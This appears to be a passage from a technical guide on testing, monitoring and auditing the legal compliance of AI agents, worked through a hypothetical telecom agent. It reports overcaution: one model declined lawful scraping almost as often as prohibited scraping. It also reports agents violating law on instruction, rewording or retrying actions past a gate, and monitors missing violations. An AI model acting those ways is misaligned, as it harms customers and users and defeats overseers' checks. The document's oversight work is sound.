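The judges' verdicts agreed with those of the human reviewers in 96.7% of runs. This is accurate enough to compare models that break the law about half the time or more, but not for the telecom company, which is trying to establish whether there were any violations at all. At that rate, the judges' verdicts would differ from the reviewers' in about 100 of its 3,000 runs. Adding judges helps less if they make the same mistakes (see "What has been measured about AI checks failing together").

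Critics asked why a model should follow EU law if nobody has told it to. Aithos responded in August with *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to*, which contains the most recent LARA results. By then it had tested eighteen models, and their compliance without legal instructions ranged from 14% to 56%. Aithos repeated the scenarios with instructions that named the jurisdiction, told the model to follow the law, quoted the relevant provisions and gave examples of the violations to avoid. Average compliance rose from 31% to 44%, and the best model reached about 70%.

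One reader objected that the company in these scenarios tells the agent to obey the law but also instructs it to do something illegal. Another replied that this is realistic, because a company's legal and marketing departments could easily contradict each other. Both points seem right. LARA shows that a general instruction to obey the law often fails to override a specific instruction to break it, but it does not show how often an agent breaks the law when its instructions are consistent.

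In *ScrapeBench*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) tested only scraping, the automated copying of website content. They asked six models to scrape the landing pages of 1,895 popular websites. Scraping was prohibited on 1,626 of these, either by the terms of service or by robots.txt, a file that specifies which pages automated programs may visit. When told only to scrape, five models almost never complied with the prohibitions, and the sixth complied in 11% of cases.

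Compliance depended heavily on the prompt. Telling Claude Opus 4.6 to comply with the site's rules raised its compliance to 40%, and adding the text of the rules raised it to about 82%. When given links to the rules, GPT-5.2 still scraped 86% of the prohibited sites, even though it opened robots.txt every time and the terms of service 83% of the time. When models gave a reason for a violation, they usually said that robots.txt allowed scraping, and they disregarded the terms of service.

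Imperial and colleagues also measured refusals on the 269 sites that did not prohibit scraping. When prompted to ignore the site's rules, Claude declined to scrape 99.7% of the sites that prohibited it, but also 98.5% of those that did not. Counting only violations would have given Claude a nearly perfect score. The telecom company's tests therefore need to include lawful requests as well as unlawful ones.

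The results were better in *Evaluating Contextual Illegality*, a study of corporate law. Its four scenarios involve routine actions, such as editing documents or trading stock, that become illegal in certain circumstances, for example during an investigation or after a bankruptcy filing. The best models consistently carried out the lawful requests and refused the unlawful ones. Models did better as agents than in a chat, though results varied substantially between models and scenarios.

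### Why the results differ

Much of the difference comes from what the researchers ask the agent to do. In LARA, the agent can obey the law only by disobeying its instructions, and the simulated user keeps pressing it to follow them. On the prohibited sites in *ScrapeBench*, completing the task is itself a violation, but nobody presses the agent to continue. The corporate-law study includes lawful and unlawful versions of the same action, so a model can do well by noticing the circumstances. Models may also have learned more about insider trading than about the AI Act's rules on inferring emotions, but none of these studies isolates that effect.

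Researchers also use different definitions of a violation. Imperial and colleagues count any visit to a content page on a site whose rules prohibit scraping as a violation, though a court might not consider every such visit unlawful. *EU-Agent-Bench* compares the details of the agent's first action with a list of criteria, which makes the verdict easy to check but misses violations that develop later in a conversation.

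To turn any of these figures into a deployment rate, a company would have to multiply it by how often that kind of situation occurs. In one LARA scenario, a telecom agent handling a plan upgrade is instructed to collect lifestyle data for advertising partners. Suppose the agent would break the law in 56% of such situations, the average failure rate LARA found with legal instructions. If it does a million runs a year and a careless manager gives an instruction like this in one run in 10,000, the company can expect 56 violations a year. If the instruction applies to every upgrade and there are 50,000 upgrades a year, the company can expect 28,000.

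Aithos warns that its compliance rates do not generalise to real deployments. They are more useful for comparing models and for identifying situations a company should prevent. For example, the telecom company's lawyers can read the agent's instructions before release and remove any that conflict with the law, which is much less work than testing how the agent resolves the conflict.

Another objection is that the tests examine a model without the safeguards a company would put around it. Ojas Rege of OneTrust, which sells compliance software, argues in Raconteur's *AI agents consistently violate EU law* that the fault lies with businesses that deploy agents without suitable controls. A model's failure rate is only one part of the calculation, since a gate could block some of the violations an agent attempts. But the company can't assume the gate will block them, and the more violations the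 agent attempts, the lower the gate's miss rate has to be.

### What remains after repairs

Companies test their agents partly to find and repair faults. The repairs improve the agent but make the test less informative, because they remove the violations that the test can detect and leave the others.

Suppose an early version of the telecom agent attempts a violation in 2% of live runs: 1.5% in situations that the templates cover and 0.5% in situations that nobody thought of. The first test finds about 45 violations in 3,000 scenarios. The engineers repair all the causes, repeat the test and find none. Treating the scenarios as independent, they calculate an upper bound of 0.1% on the violation rate. The true rate is now 0.5%, or 5,000 attempts a year, because the repairs did nothing about the situations that the templates leave out. This rate is a quarter of the original but five times the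 upper bound that the engineers calculated.

This example assumes that every repair generalises, but engineers may repair the agent's behaviour only in the scenarios that exposed the fault. An agent taught not to offer a new tariff to a customer who has objected to marketing might still recommend a new handset. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) describes a related effect, in which agents learn to optimise for visible success and neglect compliance because the benchmark rewards only finished tasks. Its proposed benchmark generates scenarios from legal texts such as the GDPR, which would at least make it harder to tune an agent to a fixed set.

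Testing one version after another also weakens the statistical evidence, even if each test uses new scenarios. Suppose ten successive versions all break the law in 0.1% of runs, and the company tests each on 3,000 new, independent scenarios. Each version has about a 5% chance of showing no violations, so the chance that at least one shows none is about 40%. If the company releases that version and reports only its last test, the stated 95% confidence is wrong. It could correct for ten attempts by requiring 99.5% confidence from each, which would raise the bound from 0.1% to about 0.18%.

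A better approach is to keep some templates away from the engineers and use them only once, after the last repair. If the company reserves 100 of its 300 templates and the agent passes them all, the upper bound is about 3%. This bound is much weaker than 0.1%, but the repairs have not biased it. If the agent fails a reserved template and the engineers repair the fault, the company needs a new reserve. It should also ask different people to write the reserved templates, perhaps starting from complaints to the regulator, since colleagues who share an office probably overlook many of the same situations.

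Repairs to the agent can also make the gate's measured miss rate too low. Engineers measure that rate by staging violations, and they tend to stage the kinds they already know about, which are also the kinds they have trained the agent not to attempt. In live use, a larger share of the attempts that reach the gate will be of kinds nobody anticipated, and the gate may miss these much more often than it missed the staged violations.

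## What runtime monitors can prevent and what they cannot see

A customer of the telecom company asks the agent why her bill went up. Her file records that she objected to marketing last year. The agent explains the increase and then drafts another message: "The 20 GB tariff would save you €4 a month. Shall I switch you?" The draft goes through the runtime monitor before it reaches her.

| Step | What happens to the draft | What can go wrong |
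|---|---|---|
| Record the event | Software between the agent and its tools intercepts the draft and records its recipient, time and text. | The offer takes a route that the software does not cover, such as a note on the next printed bill. |
| Label it | A classifier labels the data in the draft (her usage) and its purpose (marketing). | The classifier labels the purpose as billing support, because the conversation is about a bill. |
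| Evaluate the rule | The rule forbids marketing to anyone with an objection on file. The monitor finds hers. | Nobody entered the objection in the file, or the rule misstates the law. |
| Decide | The monitor refuses the draft. In a doubtful case it holds the draft and asks an employee. | The employee approves it or answers too late, or the agent rewords the offer and the new version gets through. |

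An error at any step can let the offer through, and later steps rarely correct the error. For example, if the classifier wrongly assigns the label "billing support", the monitor does not apply the marketing rule, even if the lawyers wrote that rule well.

A separate record helps with the first step. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes an invented case in which an agent emails documents and writes its own log. Every external email passes through a mail gateway that keeps a separate log. For one email, the agent's log contains only a confirmation from its own chat interface and names no permission, while the gateway's log confirms that the email went out. The telecom company could likewise record messages at its mail server instead of relying on the agent's own record.

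Errors in preparing the data can be mundane. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes a trial at a Vietnamese bank. An agent screening new customers missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a rule for converting names to the Latin alphabet had dropped the diacritics.

Rules can also be too general. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) checks recorded runs against five rules of the form "a risky action needs an earlier approval". Such a rule has to specify which object and period the approval covers. Otherwise, a customer's agreement in March to a new tariff for her own phone would also count as approval for a new tariff for her son's phone in October.

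### Rules and AI judges

A rule-based monitor applies fixed conditions to structured data. It always gives the same verdict on the same data, and a lawyer can check the conditions. An AI judge is a language model that reads the conversation and the proposed action and decides whether the action breaks a policy written in ordinary language. The company needs a judge where a duty depends on meaning, such as the duty not to make misleading statements. Either kind can serve as a gate if the agent can't override its verdict.

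Rule-based gates can be very simple. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) uses short pieces of code that check the agent's request against the database before execution. Such checks can even increase the number of tasks an agent completes, because they stop it from corrupting records without noticing.

The best-documented AI judge guards Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a fast filter first checks each risky action and leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model evaluates it again with step-by-step reasoning. On 10,000 real actions, this second stage cut the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it raised the miss rate on real dangerous actions from 6.6% to 17%.

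In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR", meaning to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history. A judge monitoring a telecom company's agent would face the same difficulty if a customer wrote "just sort out my plan" and the agent signed her up to a new 24-month contract.

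Some trade-off between misses and false alarms is unavoidable. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses a classical statistical result to show that, for any given information, each miss rate has a lowest possible false-alarm rate. Combining several judges that receive the same information can't bring false alarms below that rate. The section "What has been measured about AI checks failing together" covers whether rules and judges tend to miss the same violations, which *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) investigated.

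A monitor can judge actions much better if it also receives the source of the instruction. Ray built 123 pairs of identical actions, in which the instruction came from the user for one action and from untrusted content returned by a tool for the other. A judge that received only the action could do no better than chance, because the two actions were the same. When Ray also supplied the source of the instruction, one small model ranked the unauthorised action as riskier in 97% of pairs, but a smaller one did so in only 56%.

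No monitor, however good its rules or model, can establish a fact that is missing from its input, such as whether a daughter is authorized to see her father's bill. Anthropic deliberately accepts a gap of this kind by withholding the agent's messages and the tools' results from the judge, so that their contents can't influence it to approve something. As a result, the judge can't determine whether the agent found a job number in a database or made it up.

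A monitor should be able to report that a case is uncertain. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos et al., 2026) uses four possible verdicts instead of two, so that a component's uncertain judgment cannot produce a definite refusal. The telecom company could send the uncertain cases to its staff.

### Duties a gate can and cannot enforce

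Even a gate with perfect information can enforce only some duties. Ray calls a gate effective if it stops every violation and never interferes with a lawful run. He proves that an effective gate is possible only for prohibitions in a broad sense, meaning rules for which every breach is complete at some moment and nothing later can undo it. The gate must also be able to detect that moment from the actions so far.

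The requirement that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation fails this test. Suppose the telecom company must likewise confirm each contract change in writing. When the agent requests the change, it has not yet sent the confirmation. If the gate allows the change, the agent may never send it. Refusing the change would also block an agent that would have sent the confirmation a second later.

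*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) also concludes, for agents that make bookings, that a gate can prevent a wrong action but can't force a right one, so the remaining failures are omissions. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) gives the exact guarantee a gate can provide (see "Bounds that hold without independence") and adds that the gate leaves open what happens in the rest of the run after a refusal.

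For the telecom company's five duties, the position is as follows.

| Duty | What a gate can do | What it depends on or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No marketing after an objection | Refuse the message | A correct purpose label and a complete file |
| No contract change without recorded consent | Refuse the change | A consent record that the agent can't write itself |
| No disclosure to people without a right to the data | Refuse the disclosure | Knowing who is asking and on whose authority |
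| No misleading statements or omissions | Hold a message that a judge objects to | A judgement on which lawyers may disagree |
| Pass on requests to cancel or delete | Nothing, if the agent takes no action | The whole duty, unless the company redesigns the process |

The simplest way to redesign the process is to have ordinary software, instead of the agent, send a confirmation whenever a contract changes. The telecom company's monitor could also hold a contract change until the agent has produced the confirmation, then release both. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor that can delay an agent's action and execute it later, which lets it enforce more rules than a monitor that must allow or refuse at once.

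A third possibility is to turn the omission into a prohibited action. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the system should refuse to accept a task as complete until there is checkable evidence that the required steps took place. It found that only two of twelve public agent systems documented anything like this. The telecom company could prevent the agent from closing a conversation while a deletion request has no ticket number, but this works only if the system detects the request.

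Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuide*, measured how much a monitor misses when it checks only actions. They used a simulated customer service benchmark that includes 114 telecom tasks, and counted a task as solved only if the agent succeeded in all four attempts. Without a monitor, the agent solved 19% of the telecom tasks. A monitor that checked each change to an account raised this to only 20%, because many failures were skipped or misordered steps that involved no such change. A second model that followed the whole procedure and gave the agent its next step raised it to 61%.

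The benchmark measures compliance with a company's procedures, which only partly overlap with its legal duties. Even with the guide, only 56% of runs in a separate check reached the right result with every required step in order. The guide also costs about $0.40 per conversation. After one intervention, the gate switches off until the customer's next message, so an agent can make a forbidden change by immediately trying it again.

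### A monitor for four GDPR duties

In *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026) built a rule-based gate for four duties under the GDPR. Their monitor records a run as a sequence of events: messages from the user and the agent, tool calls and their results, consents, and erasure requests. It labels each event with the categories of personal data the event contains, such as an email address or a date of birth, and the purposes the event serves. A policy written in advance lists the permitted purposes and the data each one requires.

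| Duty | Rule |
|---|---|
| Consent | Using personal data for a purpose requires earlier consent to that purpose, unless the policy exempts it. |
| Purpose limitation | Every purpose must be on the policy's list. |
| Data minimisation | A tool call may contain only data that at least one of its purposes requires. |
| Erasure | After an erasure request, no later event may disclose an identifier of that person. |

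Written out more formally, the consent rule is:

```
for every event i, every data category c in i, and every purpose p of i:
    p is exempt, or an earlier event j < i records consent to p
```

Only the application's consent form can create a consent event. If a user writes "I already consented to marketing yesterday", the monitor treats this as ordinary text and blocks the marketing email. The monitor can forward each event, remove the data that broke the rule, or block the event. It keeps a full record for reviewers, including the events it blocked.

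A gate can apply all four rules because they are prohibitions. A prohibition is least satisfactory for erasure, because the GDPR obliges a company to delete the data, while the rule only forbids the agent from disclosing it afterwards. The agent can therefore comply even if nobody deleted the data. Kahani and colleagues exclude organisational duties, such as reporting data breaches and keeping records of processing.

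They tested the monitor on four agents: an online shop's assistant, an airline's customer service agent, a medical assistant, and a bank's assistant for registering new customers. They based the first three on published designs and wrote the fourth themselves to cover a case in which the law requires a company to collect identity data, so consent is not the legal basis. Each agent went through 400 conversations in which the user tried to provoke a violation, and 100 lawful ones. In half of the lawful conversations, the user volunteered sensitive data, which could easily cause a false alarm. The researchers used an older model, GPT-4o mini, and set it up to do whatever the user asked, so that the results would reflect the monitor and not the model's refusals.

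Without a monitor, the shop and bank agents used data without consent in every conversation designed to provoke this. Microsoft's Presidio, a tool that recognises personal data in individual messages, reduced the collection of unnecessary data but stopped almost none of the consent violations, which depend on what happened earlier. A simple keyword filter blocked nearly all the lawful bank conversations, because registering a customer requires identity data.

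The new monitor stopped every violation and raised no false alarms, but only when it received perfect labels. The researchers acknowledge that with such labels it catches every violation by construction. The result shows that they programmed the rules correctly. To test the monitor with imperfect labels, they randomly removed some data labels and counted the missed violations, then added wrong labels and counted the false alarms.

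| Labelling errors | Highest miss rate | Highest false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 12% | 16% |
| 25% | 33% | 24% |
| 50% | 60% | 54% |

These are the worst figures for any duty or agent, and many were lower. But the experiment may underestimate the problem. The researchers introduced errors into the data labels but never into the purpose labels, so the miss rate for purpose limitation stayed at 0%. Purpose is the label that matters most for the telecom company's marketing rule, and identifying it correctly is harder than recognising an email address. Real classifiers also make systematic errors rather than random ones. One that labels "this tariff would save you €4" as billing support will probably do so every time.

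The rules also represent one interpretation of the law. Kahani and colleagues gave a language model the text of the GDPR and asked it to judge 251 of the violations independently. It agreed with their criteria in 88% of cases overall but in only 71% of those about consent. The researchers attribute the lower figure to real ambiguity about when consent is necessary. Their monitor can't resolve this ambiguity because it applies the interpretation written into its rules.

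### Planting violations to measure the miss rate

The telecom company measures its monitor's miss rate by planting violations in a test environment. Engineers copy real conversations into it, replace one of the agent's actions with an unlawful one, and record whether the monitor stops it. The company can't get the miss rate by counting alarms in live use, because it doesn't know how many violations raised no alarm.

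Suppose they plant 200 violations and the monitor catches 180, so its miss rate is 10%. The company calculates the 95% upper bound on this rate, q, in the same way as for its tests before release:

```
P(at most 20 misses in 200 | q) = 0.05
q ≈ 0.14
```

The company can therefore claim a miss rate of at most about 14%, but only for violations drawn from the same mixture as the planted ones. Suppose 40 of the 200 planted violations are misleading statements, and the monitor misses half of these and catches everything else. The overall miss rate is 10%. If misleading statements make up 80% of the violations the agent attempts in live use, the monitor will miss 40% of all attempted violations. The company should report a separate miss rate for each duty, though each bound will be wider because it rests on fewer planted violations.

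In Anthropic's figures, the miss rate depends heavily on which violations are tested. The judge that missed 17% of 52 real dangerous actions missed only 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. Because there were so few real actions, the upper bound on the 17% is about 28%. An employee had refused each of these actions or somebody had flagged it later, so the sample contains none that everybody overlooked. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a miss rate of 7% on attacks designed by the safety company Apollo Research and warns against using it as the rate for real traffic.

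A planted violation is also usually a single action, but a live agent keeps acting after a refusal. Ray ran 389 tasks containing planted attacks, once with a gate and once without. In 29 tasks the attack succeeded only without the gate, but in 22 it succeeded only with the gate. The gate's refusals had changed what the agent did next. So the telecom company should let some of its trials run to the end and count a violation as caught only if the agent doesn't achieve the same result another way.

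### The price of false alarms

A company can make its monitor miss fewer violations by setting it to flag runs more readily, but most runs contain no violation, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. Suppose the telecom agent attempts a violation in 0.5% of its 1,000,000 runs, and its monitor has the same error rates per run as Anthropic's judge has per action.

| | Second stage included | Fast filter only |
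|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 4,150 | 4,670 |
| Violations missed | 850 | 330 |
| False alarms | 3,980 | 84,575 |
| Staff time at five minutes per alarm | 680 hours | 7,400 hours |

The stricter setting catches 520 more violations but causes about 80,600 more false alarms, or 155 for each additional catch. This might be worthwhile for disclosures of customer data but excessive for a slightly vague description of a tariff, so the company should choose a setting for each duty.

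Some false alarms themselves cause violations, for instance when the gate blocks a valid cancellation. Others only make the agent less useful. In another of Ray's experiments, a gate reduced successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of the agent's tool calls, and the agent completed 18% of its tasks, down from 25%.

People also bypass checks that interrupt them too often. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips all permission requests. A safety case that relies on a monitor needs evidence that the monitor is switched on.

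### When the alarm goes to a person

Companies often send doubtful cases to an employee, but the employee may approve a dangerous action. To test how well people catch such actions, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with its programming agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while Anthropic's AI judge blocked 89% of them. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

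Anthropic published these results to support making the AI judge the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Customer-service staff who know the rules might do much better. But repetition plausibly caused the decline over a session, and it could easily affect an employee who approves telecom offers all day. People seem to pay more attention when they have something substantial to consider. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests.

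For the safety case, an alarm counts as a catch only if the person reviewing it makes the right decision before the action takes effect. Suppose that in the telecom company's trial the monitor refuses 150 of the 200 planted violations, passes 40 to staff and misses 10. The staff stop 30 in time, approve 6, and respond to 4 only after a two-minute limit, when the system has already let the action through. The monitor has raised 190 alarms, but the company has prevented 180 violations, so the miss rate is 10% rather than the 5% that counting alarms would give.

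To get a realistic figure, the company has to put the planted cases into the employees' normal queue, at the usual volume of alarms, without telling them which are planted. It also has to decide what happens when nobody responds. Refusing a contract change after two minutes would have prevented the four late cases with little inconvenience, since the customer can ask again. But a cancellation request should go through by default, because leaving it unanswered could itself breach the company's duty.

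## What audits after the fact can establish

If the monitor fails to stop the tariff offer to the customer who objected to marketing, she receives an unlawful message, and the audit is the company's next chance to notice. An auditor who reads her run can get the company to apologise, undo any tariff change and correct the label that let the offer through. If the auditor found the run in a random sample, it also helps the company estimate how many other customers received such offers. A company can use audits to limit the harm from violations or to estimate how often they happen, but it has to choose the runs differently for each purpose.

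### Choosing which runs to read

To limit harm, auditors should read the runs most likely to contain a violation. Suppose, again for illustration, that the telecom company's monitor misses 500 violations a year, and 100 of them occur in 2,000 conversations that customers later complained about. Auditors who recognise 80% of violations would find about 80 by reading these conversations, but probably one or none in a random sample of the same size.

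But the company can't work out the year's total from those 80 findings. After a correction for violations the auditors overlook, 5% of the conversations with complaints contain a violation. Applying that rate to 1,000,000 runs would give 50,000 violations instead of 500. Auditors can also underestimate the total if they read only contract renewals, because finding nothing wrong there doesn't show whether the agent discloses bills to strangers.

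To estimate the total number of violations, auditors need to give every run a known, nonzero chance of selection. That chance can differ between kinds of run. For example, the company could sample 1,000 of its 50,000 tariff changes and 1,000 of the other 950,000 runs. Each violation found among the tariff changes then represents 50, and each one found elsewhere represents 950. The company learns more about tariff changes this way but less about everything else. Even if the auditors found no violations in the other runs, the upper bound for those runs would be about 3,550.

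The sample should consist mainly of runs that the monitor passed, because those runs contain most of the violations that took effect. Auditors who read only flagged runs can tell the company how many alarms were false but not how many violations the monitor missed. Flagged runs still matter for the estimate if an employee approved the action or the system let it through after a time limit. There may be few enough of these for the auditors to read them all.

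Auditors can sample only the runs in the log. Financial auditors check whether a ledger is complete by starting from other documents, such as delivery notes, and looking for the matching entries. The telecom company's auditors could start from contract changes in the billing system, or emails on the mail server, and look in the log for the runs that produced them.

The timing of an audit matters for duties to act. If a customer asks the company to delete her old address, an auditor who reads the conversation a week later can't yet tell whether the company will meet the one-month deadline. Auditors should therefore sample runs old enough for the deadline to have passed, and check the customer's file as well as the conversation.

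A random sample also shows what kinds of conversation the agent has, even if it contains no violations. The company's safety case includes the claim that its tests resemble live use. If 40 of the 2,000 sampled conversations are with people acting for a customer and no test template covers such people, that claim is false. The sample can miss rarer kinds of conversation. One that makes up 0.1% of runs, or 1,000 a year, has about a 14% chance of not appearing in it.

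### The bound from a clean audit

Suppose the auditors read 2,000 random unflagged runs and find no violation. If p is the share of unflagged runs that contain a violation and s is the auditors' sensitivity, each sampled run has a probability of p × s of leading to a finding. The 95% upper bound follows as it did for a clean test, with p × s in place of p:

```
(1 − p × s)^n = 0.05
p = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / s
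p = (1 − 0.05^(1/2000)) / 0.8 ≈ 0.19%
```

Nearly all of the 1,000,000 runs are unflagged, so the audit result is compatible with up to about 1,900 violations a year, almost twice the 1,000 that the company tolerates. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the auditors would have to read about 3,750 runs without finding a violation, which would take 625 hours at ten minutes each.

The audit bound has an important advantage over the bound from testing. It comes from real conversations with the gate in operation, so the company doesn't have to assume that invented scenarios resemble live use. The section "Bounds that hold without independence" covers how to combine the audit bound with the results of tests and monitor trials.

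The company can't tell from a clean audit whether the year was good or mediocre. If 500 of the unflagged runs each contain a violation, the auditors have about a 45% chance of finding none in their sample. If they find one, the upper bound on the violation rate rises to about 0.3%, or 3,000 violations. The company shouldn't treat this as proof of a serious problem, but it also can't dismiss it as an isolated case.

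The bound applies to the average over the year, so it can hide a bad period. Suppose the company installs an update in September and replaces it two months later. Only about 333 of the 2,000 sampled runs come from those two months, so the upper bound for that version is about 1.1%. The company could instead audit about 167 runs each month, at the same total cost. If an update caused violations in 1% of runs, the auditors would have roughly a 74% chance of finding one in the first month, rather than having to wait until the end of the year.

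### Measuring what the auditors overlook

The company can check the 80% figure for the auditors' sensitivity with planted violations, as it does for the monitor. If the auditors catch 40 of 50, their measured sensitivity is 80%, but with so few planted runs the true figure could be as low as about 68% at 95% confidence. Using 68% in the formula raises the bound to 0.22%, or about 2,200 violations. Because either estimate could be wrong, the company can claim only 90% confidence in that bound.

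Engineers plant only the kinds of violation they think of, so the company could also ask senior lawyers to spend an hour on each of a few hundred runs that the auditors had read in ten minutes each. If the lawyers identify ten violations and the auditors had caught eight of them, the auditors' sensitivity is about 80% for violations that senior lawyers can recognise.

### Estimating the total from two auditors' findings

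Ecologists developed capture–recapture to count wild animals. They catch, mark and release some fish, then catch a second batch and see what share of it is marked. If the second batch is a fair sample, they can use that share to estimate what fraction of the whole population was in the first batch.

A company can do the same with two auditors who read the same runs without consulting each other. Suppose they read 1,000 conversations that customers complained about. Auditor A finds 40 violations and Auditor B finds 30, and 24 of these are the same. B has therefore found 24 of A's 40, or 60%. If B also finds 60% of all the violations, B's 30 imply a total of 50:

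```
estimated total = (A's findings × B's findings) / shared findings
                = (40 × 30) / 24
                = 50
```

Together the auditors have found 46 different violations, so by this estimate only four remain undetected. A's estimated sensitivity is 80%, since A found 24 of the 30 violations that B found. The company appears to have measured how good its auditors are without planting any violations.

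The estimate would be too low if there were 50 more violations that neither auditor could recognise. In these conversations, the agent quoted a price that had changed that morning, and the old price list is not in the log. A would still find 40 violations and B 30, with 24 in common, so the estimate would stay at 50 although the true total was 100. A's real sensitivity would be 40%, not 80%. If it were equally low for the random sample of 2,000 unflagged runs, the upper bound from a clean audit would be 0.37%, or about 3,700 violations a year.

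The estimate can be badly wrong even if both auditors have some chance of finding every violation. Suppose there are 50 obvious violations, each of which an auditor finds 90% of the time, and 50 subtle ones, each of which an auditor finds 10% of the time. Each auditor will find about 50 violations, and about 41 of those will be found by both. The estimate is then 61, when the true number is 100. The auditors agree mostly because the same violations are easy for both to find.

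The estimate can be too high if the auditors have different specialities. If A knows data protection law and B knows consumer law, they might share only 6 findings instead of 24, and the estimate would be 200. To avoid this, the company could ask both auditors to check compliance with the same duties, or calculate a separate total for each duty. Auditors with similar training are more likely to overlook the same things, so it is usually safer to treat the estimate as a minimum. A large estimate is good evidence that the auditors are missing violations, but a small one is weak evidence that they aren't.

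### The audit risk model

Financial auditors also look for errors that a company's own controls have let through. They use the audit risk model, which has three components, to plan how much checking to do. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US audit regulator, defines audit risk in its standard AS 1101 as the risk that an auditor gives an inappropriate opinion when the accounts contain a material misstatement.

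| Component | In financial auditing | Rough equivalent for the telecom company |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent risk | The susceptibility of an item in the accounts to material misstatement, before considering any controls | How often the agent attempts a violation |
| Control risk | The risk that the company's controls fail to prevent or detect the misstatement in time | The monitor's miss rate |
| Detection risk | The risk that the auditor's procedures fail to detect it | The audit's miss rate |

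AS 1101 describes audit risk as a function of these components without prescribing a formula. Textbooks, and US guidance on audit sampling from the 1980s, multiply them:

```
audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk
```

If an auditor accepts an audit risk of 5% and estimates inherent risk at 100% and control risk at 50%, the allowable detection risk is 10%. If the controls look better and the auditor lowers the estimate of control risk to 20%, the allowable detection risk rises to 25%, so the auditor can check less. An auditor who trusts the controls too much will therefore do less of the work that could reveal the mistake.

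Accounting researchers have long criticised the model for treating its components as independent. Cushing and Loebbecke raised the problem in a 1983 survey of approaches to audit risk. ISA 400, a former international auditing standard, acknowledged part of it, stating that managers often design controls in response to inherent risk. The two are therefore highly interrelated in many cases, according to the standard, and assessing them separately could lead to an inappropriate risk assessment.

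Multiplying the risks is correct if each factor is conditional on the previous one. Control risk must then be the monitor's miss rate on violations the agent actually attempts, and detection risk must be the auditors' miss rate on violations the monitor missed. Using a miss rate measured on a different set of violations is a mistake.

Suppose the agent attempts a violation in 0.5% of runs, the monitor misses 10% of attempts, and auditors who read every run miss 20%. Multiplying these rates gives 100 undetected violations per million runs. But the 20% may come from a trial that included many obvious violations. If the auditors miss 60% of the violations that got past the monitor, 300 remain undetected. The company should therefore measure its auditors' sensitivity on planted violations that the monitor failed to flag. Checks tend to miss the same violations, for reasons explained in the next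 section, "Why miss rates cannot simply be multiplied".

One remedy is to compare the company's findings with records that somebody else keeps. This happened to the self-driving taxi company Waymo.

### Waymo and the cameras on school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and to stay stopped. The rule is clear, and an outsider can check whether drivers follow it. School buses in Austin carry cameras that record vehicles passing while the stop arms are extended. By late January 2026, the school district had documented 23 illegal passes by Waymo's driverless taxis and reported them to the police, according to Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026).

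The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had opened an investigation the previous October because of a single media report from Atlanta. A Waymo taxi had stopped for a school bus, then driven around it near children who were getting off. In its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened, partly because Waymo's vehicles were covering about two million miles a week.

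Waymo had found part of the problem itself. Its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), states that its field monitoring identified an incident on 22 September that it later recognised as the first known case of the defect. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such incidents and traced it to a software release that Waymo had deployed widely in mid-September. The release had changed how the vehicles predicted what other road users would do, so a vehicle waiting for a school bus could determine that it was in the bus's way and drive on. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and decided in December to recall them.

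The cameras were especially useful after the repair. Transport Topics reported in *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* that the school district complained that five of the 19 violations it had documented by then occurred after Waymo's 5 November letter offering reassurance about its software updates. Some of those five may have involved vehicles still waiting for the update, which took until 17 November to reach the whole fleet, but the delay can't explain the violations in January.

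The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo taxi stopped correctly for a bus and prompted a remote human assistant to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", although the bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were extended, and the taxi drove past. Because a person made the mistake this time, the repaired software could have been working as Waymo intended. Auditors who checked only whether the original defect had returned would have missed that mistake.

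In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate. Most of the incidents it is examining happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

Citation counts can miss violations, however, because a citation requires somebody to record the violation and the police to act on it. The September incident that Waymo identified as the first known case did not lead to a citation. Many schools also close for the summer, which leaves fewer buses to pass.

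The cameras also can't show how Waymo compares with human drivers. Waymo told CBS News (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*) that its vehicles safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses each week across the United States and perform better than people. It added that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year. But there are far more human drivers than Waymo taxis, so testing the claim would require knowing how often each group encounters a stopped bus in Austin.

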